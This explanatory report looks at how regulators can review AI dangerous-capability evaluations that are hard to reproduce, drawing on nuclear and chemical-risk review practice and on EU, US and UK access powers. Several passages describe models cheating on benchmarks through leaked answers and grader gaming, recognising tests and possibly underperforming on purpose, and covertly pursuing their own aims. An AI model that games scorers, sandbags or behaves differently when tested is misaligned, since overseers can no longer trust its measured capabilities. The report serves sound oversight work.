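# How regulators can review dangerous-capability evaluations that are hard to reproduce

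## What is under review and why it is hard to reproduce

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, the development of chemical or biological weapons, and AI research that the model carries out by itself. Developers cite the results when they argue that a model is safe to train further or to release. A regulator, an auditor or a government institute may then have to judge that evidence. Few of them have the developer's model, software and computing budget, so they often cannot repeat the evaluation.

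### How an evaluation enters a safety case

The evidence usually supports a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

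Safety cases come from older industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they have a growing place in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Buhl and colleagues cite some safety engineers who think that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

Capability tests matter most when a developer argues that its model cannot cause serious harm even if it tries, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. The developer breaks that claim down into capability thresholds that the model must not reach, and offers test results to show that it stays below each one. These thresholds often come from the developer's own policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google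 DeepMind, each of which sets thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Once a model passes a threshold, the developer needs another kind of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm from the claim that it is capable but restrained by controls.

The inability argument has two weaknesses even if the test is flawless. Buhl and colleagues note that the safety case must also justify the threshold, by showing that a model below it is safe enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests yield only lower bounds. A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the reported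 number is right and whether more effort would have raised it.

### The seven links, in an invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has its new model attempt a simulated network intrusion 1,000 times and records 40 successes, a rate of 4%. The developer's policy sets a threshold of 8%, so the developer concludes that the model is below it.

An evaluation pipeline, the whole chain from model version to reported result, produced that 4%. It has seven links.

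**Model version.** The developer may have tested the model it plans to release, an earlier snapshot, or a variant without safeguards. If a model refuses to attack a network, the refusal is little evidence of whether the model could do it. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, asks for a "helpful only" version as well as the public version, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

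**Elicitation** is the effort to draw out the model's best performance. UK AISI lists prompt design, sampling settings, extra training, ways around safeguards and added software as methods, but says it cannot yet claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Test results can therefore understate what a model can do. They can also overstate it if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

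A scaffold is the software that lets a model act over many steps, use tools and manage its memory. Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory flaw) in one benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a different scaffold can still change which tasks a model solves, even where its overall score does not improve.

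The **simulated environment** here is the practice network, including its machines, files and planted flaws. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for testers to wipe and rebuild the environment before every trial. Otherwise, traces of one intrusion could help or hinder the next, and the 1,000 runs would not be independent. The network also stands in for a real target, so somebody has to show that it represents one fairly.

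**Scorer.** The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. In many cyber tests the agent must find a "flag" hidden in the target system. A program can check the flag, but an agent can still pass by cheating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its own logs and found models that had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks. CAISI describes two kinds of cheating, both of which inflate scores. In solution contamination, the answer reaches the agent from elsewhere, and in grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. Scores can also be too low, because a broken tool can make a capable model fail. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reading transcripts partly because they expose plain faults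 in tools and tasks. In the invented example, if 40 of the 960 failures were recorded wrongly, the correct success rate would be 8%.

If the runs are independent, the usual 95% interval around 40 successes in 1,000 extends from about 3.0% to 5.4%, well below the threshold. But the 1,000 runs might be 100 attempts at each of ten tasks, which would make them weaker evidence about network intrusion in general than 1,000 independent runs would be. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, recommend explicit statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and how much each source contributes to the variation.

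**Comparison with the threshold.** The 8% has to refer to the same quantity as the 4%. Suppose the policy was meant to cover an attacker who can keep trying. At 4% per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success. UK AISI says it aims to define in advance which results count as above a threshold, which leaves less room for choosing the comparison afterwards.

### Four things a reviewer may mean by "reproduce"

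The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across studies that each collect new data on the same question. This distinction doesn't fit AI agents well, because running the same code again produces new data. It is more useful for a reviewer to separate four activities.

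| Activity | What the reviewer does in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Recompute from the records | Takes the logs of the 1,000 runs, applies the scoring rule and the statistics again, and checks the 40 and the 4% |
| Rerun the same pipeline | Sends the same model, with the same scaffold, into the same simulated network another 1,000 times |
| Reach the conclusion by another method | Measures intrusion ability with other tasks or with human experts, and sees whether the model again falls short of the threshold |
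| Trace the reasoning | Follows the documents from "below the threshold" back to the runs and assumptions, and runs nothing |

Recomputing should reproduce the results almost exactly, and it is a natural way to catch errors in counting or scoring. It requires the full records, which are large. Researchers collected 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from ten attempts by each of nine models at 71 cyber tasks. Many were longer than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, the transcripts in the invented example would total ten million words.

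Records are also sensitive because they can expose a developer's trade secrets, and because the log of a successful intrusion shows others how to carry one out. UK AISI splits its own staff into groups with different access on a need-to-know basis. A developer may therefore offer an outside reviewer only summaries or edited logs, from which nobody can recompute the 4%. Even complete logs leave open whether the elicitation was strong enough, because weak elicitation also produces consistent records.

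Chance is the first obstacle to reproducing a result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve agent set-ups on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always give the same output, because the servers' arithmetic and batching differ slightly from run to run. Runs usually diverged early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and small differences then grew into different strategies. Those figures come from programming tests with much higher success rates, so they do not carry over to a 4% result like the one in the invented example. But sampling error alone means that a perfect rerun of that example would usually land anywhere between about 2.3% and 5.7%, so a reviewer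 who obtained 5% would not have refuted the original result.

Reruns can also be expensive, and outsiders may lack access to the model. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues took 60,000 runs and 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it used models that outsiders can obtain. Often they cannot obtain the model at all, or not for long. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which AI agents build climate models, is carefully documented. It lists the version number of each scaffold, used one software image for every run, and released the graders with checksums that identify each component. But it accessed the Claude, GPT and Gemini models through subscriptions, so if a company retires one of those versions, nobody can rerun the test on it, even with complete records. The surrounding software also changes, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that results are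 highly sensitive to tool versions and to drift in the environment. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the scaffold and the simulated network may exist only on the developer's own systems.

A second method avoids the developer's software but still needs a version of the model whose relevant abilities have not been limited. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a study by outside researchers, could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The second method also relies on proxies, because nobody can responsibly check a claim about large-scale harm by attempting the harm.

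The National Academies caution that a failure to replicate does not by itself show that something is wrong, and that finding the reason takes time and money. Matching results can also mislead, because two teams that both put little effort into elicitation will agree that the model is weak.

Tracing is the only activity open to almost any reviewer, because it requires neither the model nor a computing budget. The obstacle is missing documentation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six outsiders' review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools. They also could not tell which Google staff would use it, what they would use it for, or how long the argument was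 meant to hold.

The reviewers found a gap that no rerun would have exposed. Google DeepMind had argued that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone concealing anything. Tracing cannot, however, confirm that the reported runs took place as described.

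Reviewers also cannot count on a settled format for any of this material. In its 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about scaffolds, reliability and test environment set-up.

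### The comparison with reactor licensing

Nuclear regulators have long worked with evidence that they cannot fully reproduce. Nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a working power station to see whether the emergency cooling would work. US rules require the applicant to calculate the outcome instead, using what the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* calls an "evaluation model". This consists of one or more computer programs and everything else needed to apply them to a particular accident, including mathematical models, assumptions, parameter values, and procedures for handling inputs and outputs. The regulator compares the results with fixed limits, such as a peak temperature of 2,200 °F for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

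A regulator reviewing a dangerous-capability evaluation must decide how far to trust a result produced by a long chain of somebody else's tools. Regulators face a similar problem in reactor licensing, which makes it a useful source of review methods.

The comparison is limited mainly because AI models change with each release, while the water and steel that reactor codes simulate behave the same from year to year. The federal rule requires comparison of reactor codes with applicable experimental data, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff guide *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) calls for tests of single phenomena and of their interactions. For AI, evidence that an evaluation pipeline worked well on the last model may not hold for the new one.

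A model may also behave differently when tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which would lower a figure like the invented 4%. However, Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, and the evidence on how this ability affects their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined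 to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

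## How much results change when the team or the setup changes

Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that chance alone moves the score of an unchanged pipeline by a few percentage points. A new team that builds its own pipeline, or the same team with one part changed, can get a very different result. Older safety fields have measured the size of such differences by having several teams analyse the same plant or experiment.

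### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, an EU project in which seven experienced teams analysed the danger that the same ammonia store posed to its neighbours. The teams included the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research institute TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, and ammonia arrived by ship, road tanker and pipeline.

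All seven teams received the same documents, could visit the site once and could ask its staff questions. Each team then chose its own methods and software. Each was to assess eleven set accidents, such as a burst pipe or a ruptured tank, as well as the accidents it identified itself. Two other research institutes compared the results.

Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and their estimates differed enormously. For a rupture of the arm that unloads road tankers, the estimates ranged from about once in 6.7 million years to about once in 270 years, a factor of 25,000.

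Much of the disagreement was about plain facts about the plant. For a ten-inch ammonia pipe, one team's estimate was about 8,500 times another's. The team with the lower estimate assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while the other assumed 900 metres in use all year. The length accounts for a factor of 9 and the hours for a factor of 438, or about 3,900 together. The second team also used twice the failure rate per metre, which brings the total to about 7,900 and explains nearly the whole gap.

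The project then had the teams recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The gap between those two teams' estimates fell to a factor of two, which is the difference between the failure rates they used. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest across all the teams that supplied one.

| Accident | Each team's own plant data | Common plant data |
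|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of the eight-inch pipe that feeds the store | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Rupture of the road tanker unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a road tanker's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the road tanker arm. That is fair for the pipes but understates the spread for the ship arm. For the road tanker's tank, the spread grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

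One team caused most of the spread in the estimates for the road tanker arm. Without that team, the estimates differ by a factor of 40. The team had split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges wrongly. Published failure data covered only the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. Its estimate may still have been closer to the truth than the rest, since trucks do sometimes move while connected, so a reviewer who discards the extreme result may discard the most complete analysis.

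The teams also interpreted the accident descriptions differently. One described a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some teams assumed that the entire contents escaped into the air at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. For the same weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

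Some of the disagreement reflected gaps in knowledge. When refrigerated ammonia spills onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the evaporated share ranged from 8% to 60%. Their danger distances for a ruptured ship's tank ran from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Where the physics was well understood, as with the flow out of a pipe connected to a tank, the results were much closer, and the remaining differences came from one coefficient in a standard equation.

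These gaps would have changed real decisions. For a ruptured pressurised tank, a planner would have kept people 570 metres away using one team's figures and 3,800 metres away using another's. But the teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, and the teams that calculated the risk to the whole population all found it above the limit that Dutch planners use. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, that limit is 10 people affected, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. The limit was easy to exceed because the project had deliberately invented a dense population around the plant.

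### The "user effect" in reactor codes

The ASSURANCE teams used different software, which might explain part of the spread, but teams in reactor safety have got different answers even from the same software. In international exercises under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, many groups calculate the course of one experiment on a test rig, and their calculations are then compared with the measurements. D'Auria (1990), in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, noticed that participants using the same version of the same code still disagreed, and named this the "user effect".

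The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines user effects as any differences between calculations that use the same code version and the same plant or facility specifications. It reports that results varied widely in several exercises, whichever code the participants used. An earlier review that it summarises concluded that users had a dominant effect on the codes' predictions.

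This happens because the code leaves many decisions to the user. Most reactor codes represent the plant as a network of one-dimensional sections, so users have to decide how to divide a three-dimensional vessel, and they do it differently. They also choose between alternative physical models, set uncertain values such as pressure losses, fill in missing information about the test rig, and may override the time steps. Experienced users sometimes adjust the inputs to compensate for a known weakness in the code, which can improve the answer but makes it harder for others to reproduce. The field expected a new generation of codes to reduce the effect drastically, but later exercises showed that they had not.

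"User effect" can also be a convenient label for causes that nobody has identified. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan et al., 1993) found that the label hid other factors. One such factor is the computer. According to the agency's 1998 report, the machine and the compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the machine can run) noticeably affect results, even with recent code versions.

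The design of an exercise determines whether it can separate these causes. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes six organisations that calculated the same cooling test with five codes. Only one code can have been used twice, so most of the differences between users were also differences between codes. *Effect of RELAP5/MOD3.2 user options on calculated results* instead kept one code and one accident, a small pipe break in a Westinghouse reactor design, and deliberately varied the user's choices. The analysts divided the plant into sections in three different ways, and separately switched off one physical model and changed the starting temperature of the core. A reviewer can ask an AI developer for the same kind of test, with one setting changed at a time.

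The largest of these exercises, BEMUSE, ran from 2004 to 2010. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) lists fourteen participants and six families of code. Several participants shared a code, and two institutions each entered twice with different codes, so the organisers could compare both users and codes. The exercise began with an experiment in a small test reactor, for which measurements existed. It then moved to a full-size power station, where predictions cannot be checked directly because suitable measurements are lacking (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *BEMUSE Phase VI Report*, 2011).

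All participants in the experiment first met set criteria for agreement with the rig's geometry and its steady state before the simulated accident. This removed the kind of disagreement over basic facts that had inflated the ASSURANCE results. Even so, Glaeser and colleagues conclude that users' skill, experience and knowledge remain important for the quality of the results.

BEMUSE participants also had to give an uncertainty range for each result. Most ran their code many times with randomly drawn inputs, but each participant decided which inputs to treat as uncertain, so the ranges left out uncertainty in whatever the team held fixed. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' central estimates.

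The same caution applies to the invented intrusion test. Its interval of 3.0% to 5.4% covers only sampling variation within one pipeline, so it does not show what another competent team would have found.

### Scaffolds, scoring rules and statistics in AI tests

Three results from 2026 show how much the setup matters when testing AI models. They come from general capability tests, so they do not show how much the same changes would affect a cyber or biology result.

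A model's score can change substantially with the scaffold, which some testers call a harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of interactive environments that people can solve. On the same day, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the standard harness is the same for every company's model.

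Both numbers can be correct, because they measure different things. The standard harness is better for ranking models against each other. A safety reviewer usually wants to know what a model can do when its user has good tools, so the higher figure is more relevant. A developer who reported only a result from a standard scaffold would not have told the reviewer this, even if the result was accurate.

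Scoring rules can change results even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, though the two higher values are rough at best because METR had warned in May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

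In the invented intrusion test, the rule for scoring leaked answers could decide whether the result exceeds the threshold. Suppose that in 60 of the runs the developer recorded as failures, the model obtained the flag by finding a leaked answer. The success rate is 4% if those runs count as failures, 4.3% (40 out of 940) if they are left out, and 10%, which is above the threshold, if they count as successes. None of these rules is obviously right. Finding a leaked answer is no evidence that the model can break into a network, but a run that ended in cheating also doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded honestly.

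The statistical model had a smaller effect than the scoring rule. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published in March 2026, METR reported a correction to its modelling that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A change of that size would matter for a result close to a threshold.

The Naptime scaffold raised scores on a test of cyber capability from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart add that even without such a jump, scores often rise steadily and significantly while the underlying model stays the same. A developer's result therefore reflects the techniques available at the time, and a second team that tests the same model a year later should expect a higher score.

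### Which causes documentation can cure

The causes behind these differences fall into four groups, and better documentation helps with some far more than others.

| Cause | Examples | What documentation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Identical runs of an AI agent that end differently | Show how many runs there were and how much they varied, but not remove the variation |
| Analyst choices | Length of pipe, division of a reactor vessel, effort spent on prompts | Correct mistaken facts and expose judgements, but not settle which judgement is right |
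| Tool differences | Gas dispersion models, compilers, scaffolds | Identify the tool and its version, but not measure its effect |
| Differences in the question asked | Meaning of "catastrophic rupture", treatment of cheating, tools allowed to the attacker | Remove most of the disagreement, if everyone agrees on the definitions beforehand |

The ASSURANCE recalculation is the best evidence that documentation helps only when someone has the missing facts. Once the project gave every team the same pipe length and hours of use, the spread for the ten-inch pipe fell from 20,000 to 6. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the earlier differences over such facts to the limited involvement of the plant's staff, and partly to ambiguous wording of the accidents the teams were assigned. The same step did little to reduce the spread for the road tanker arm, because nobody had good data on how often trucks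 move while connected.

Differences in the question asked are easy to fix, and fixing them has a large benefit. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise, above the failure data and the physical models. They recommend very precise definitions of the catastrophic accidents on which decisions rest. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a written statement of what counts as a success, how runs with cheating are handled, how many attempts the attacker gets and what tools the attacker may use.

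Analysts' choices need fuller records. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommended in 1998 that documentation should let a reader trace every figure in a model to its origin and see why the analyst chose it when references conflict. The agency also wanted a record of every sensitivity run, in which the analyst changes an input to see how the result changes. Without such records, analysts can adjust unrealistic values until their errors cancel out and the result looks right. A developer could likewise try twenty scaffolds and report only the one that gives a convenient score, and only a full list of attempts would reveal this.

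The agency also recommended a frozen version of the code, so that the tool doesn't change unnoticed, and a fixed written method, so that every user sets out the problem in the same way. Both reduce the user effect, but the agency says that nobody can avoid it completely and that detailed guidelines cannot replace training and experience. Lauridsen and colleagues also want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authority to evaluate them, but concede that complete reporting is difficult.

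Reviewers need an experiment to judge the effect of tool differences, because even perfect documentation of a developer's scaffold won't show what a better scaffold would have achieved. Comparisons between teams also miss any fault that all the teams share. Audits have found faulty test items in some benchmarks, and if several teams use the same faulty benchmark, those items will distort every team's score in the same way and won't cause any difference between the scores.

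### How much spread to expect before suspecting an error

How much two results differ depends on what they have in common. If a reviewer applies the developer's scoring rule to the developer's records, the numbers should match apart from rounding. Any larger gap means there is a mistake, missing records or an undisclosed rule.

If the reviewer reruns the same pipeline, the results should differ only by chance. In the invented example, a rerun result well outside the range of 2.3% to 5.7% suggests that the model version, the environment or the scaffold has changed.

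Results can differ much more when a second team uses its own pipeline. Experienced teams estimating the frequency of rare chemical accidents from the same plant data commonly differed by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes by much more. That range does not transfer directly to AI scores, which cannot exceed 100%. The AI examples show that changing the scaffold can move a score by 37 or 66 percentage points, but not how often this happens, because each example compares only two set-ups and people notice and publish the striking ones. If a second team measured 12% in the invented example, the reviewer would not yet have grounds to accuse the developer of an error. The sensible next step is to compare definitions, then scaffolds and elicitation effort, and to look for a mistake only if those do not explain the gap.

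If the two teams answered different questions, the size of the gap between their results doesn't indicate error. The seventh ASSURANCE team, for example, counted how many independent failures would have to coincide before an accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies. On that measure, the rupture of a road tanker's tank was among the most likely accidents, while the other six teams all placed it among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers means little without judging how good each one is.

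Even an expected spread in results can invalidate a safety case. If one competent team gets 4% and another gets 12%, and the threshold is 8%, the developer has not shown that its model is below the threshold, even if neither team made a mistake. The higher result also deserves more weight if the successes are genuine, because tests give only a lower bound on the model's capability. If several independent set-ups instead give results between 0.1% and 1%, the results differ by a factor of ten, but all of them are below the threshold. Reviewers should therefore compare the spread with the distance to the threshold before investigating why the results differ.

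## Legal powers and access to the evidence

A reviewer who wants to know why one team measured 4% and another 12% needs the developer's definitions, scaffold and logs. Whether the developer must provide them depends on the law or, where no law applies, on what it has agreed to. As of late November 2026, the European Commission can demand this evidence and fine a company that refuses. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, and the UK's testing institute relies on them entirely.

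### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026) summarises the additional duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period, so a reviewer should check the release date first.

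Four articles of the Act matter most for evaluation evidence. Mondaq has published a legal guide to three of them (91, 92 and 101).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information from the provider | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, and demand access to do so | The information from Article 91 is not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
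| 93 | Require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To demand risk reduction, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern from an Article 92 evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores an Article 91 request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

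The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A reviewer who intends to rely on an answer has a reason to make a formal request under Article 91, because the fine for misleading information applies to answers given under that article.

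Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API (an interface that lets software query the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and it must adopt implementing rules on how evaluations run and how it selects the experts. In the invented example, the Commission could use Article 92 to query the model and try its own intrusion tasks. But the article does not mention the developer's scaffold, simulated network or scorer. Article 91 covers documents that describe these components, but it is less clear that the Commission could insist on receiving working copies, which it would need to rerun the developer's evaluation.

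The Commission may not want to depend on the developer's tools. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise, describes the Commission's work on its own secure test environments. These would let it test a model without the developer's software, but any gap between its score and the developer's would then be hard to interpret.

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. Under the Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the alert can lead to an Article 92 evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

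The Act's powers over people and premises are narrower. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a product a developer has built on its own model, but Mondaq's account includes no equivalent power for the models themselves. A reviewer of a capability evaluation therefore cannot count on being able to question the engineers who ran it.

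External evaluators whom a developer brings in also have few clear commitments to hold the developer to. The EU's code of practice, which is voluntary and helps companies show compliance, calls for them to get "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code does not specify what this means in practice. They add that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

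### The first information requests

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, possibly because of a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

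According to Mondaq, one group of requests dealt with model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other dealt with copyright and training data. Boursorama reports more than thirty companies across both groups, while Mondaq reports more than thirty in the copyright group alone. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

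On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The requests show that the Commission treats external evaluation as a proper subject for a binding request, which helps a reviewer who later wants to see what an outside evaluator told a developer. They do not establish that anyone broke the law.

### Voluntary access in the United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal AI law gives a regulator a power like Article 92. The White House has instead drafted a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), only a select group of companies will know the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the draft covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but leaves out open models, and that it does not clearly define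 "state-of-the-art". Because the framework is secret, an outside reviewer who learns that a model was vetted under it cannot tell which tests were used or what counted as a pass.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is public but voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites it as one reason for letting outside assessors in. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so an auditor gets only the access that the company's contract provides.

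The federal government can still put heavy pressure on a developer. The National (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. This restricted who could use the models but gave no reviewer a right to see evaluation records.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither duty gives an outside reviewer the logs of a particular evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 comes closer, with annual independent audits from 2028, although a developer may release several models between audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have AI auditors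 enrol with a state agency.

Courts can also order the parties to a lawsuit to disclose documents. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and a reviewer needs the evidence before the model is in use.

UK AISI tests models only with their developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. A developer breaks no law if it leaves UK AISI out of a round of testing, gives it access only a few days before release, or withholds the "helpful only" version that the institute asks for. UK AISI can decline to give a view, or it can report that it had too little access, but it cannot make the developer provide more.

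### What each depth of access lets a reviewer conclude

A reviewer usually gets one of four kinds of access, by law or by agreement: seeing only documents, querying the model, rerunning the developer's pipeline, or working inside the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. It relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions mainly concern one system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At higher levels, auditors take progressively less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term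 goal for the leading developers, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons.

These levels depend on an audit's scope and methods as well as its access, so they do not match the four forms exactly. The table's last column shows the highest level that each form could plausibly support, based on those descriptions.

| Access | What the reviewer could conclude in the invented example | Highest plausible level |
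|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The argument from 40 successes to "below the threshold" is sound, if the documents are accurate | Below AAL-1 |
| Querying the model | The model can, or did not in these tests, carry out the intrusions that the reviewer tried | AAL-1 |
| Rerunning the pipeline | The developer's set-up does produce a rate near 4% | AAL-1 |
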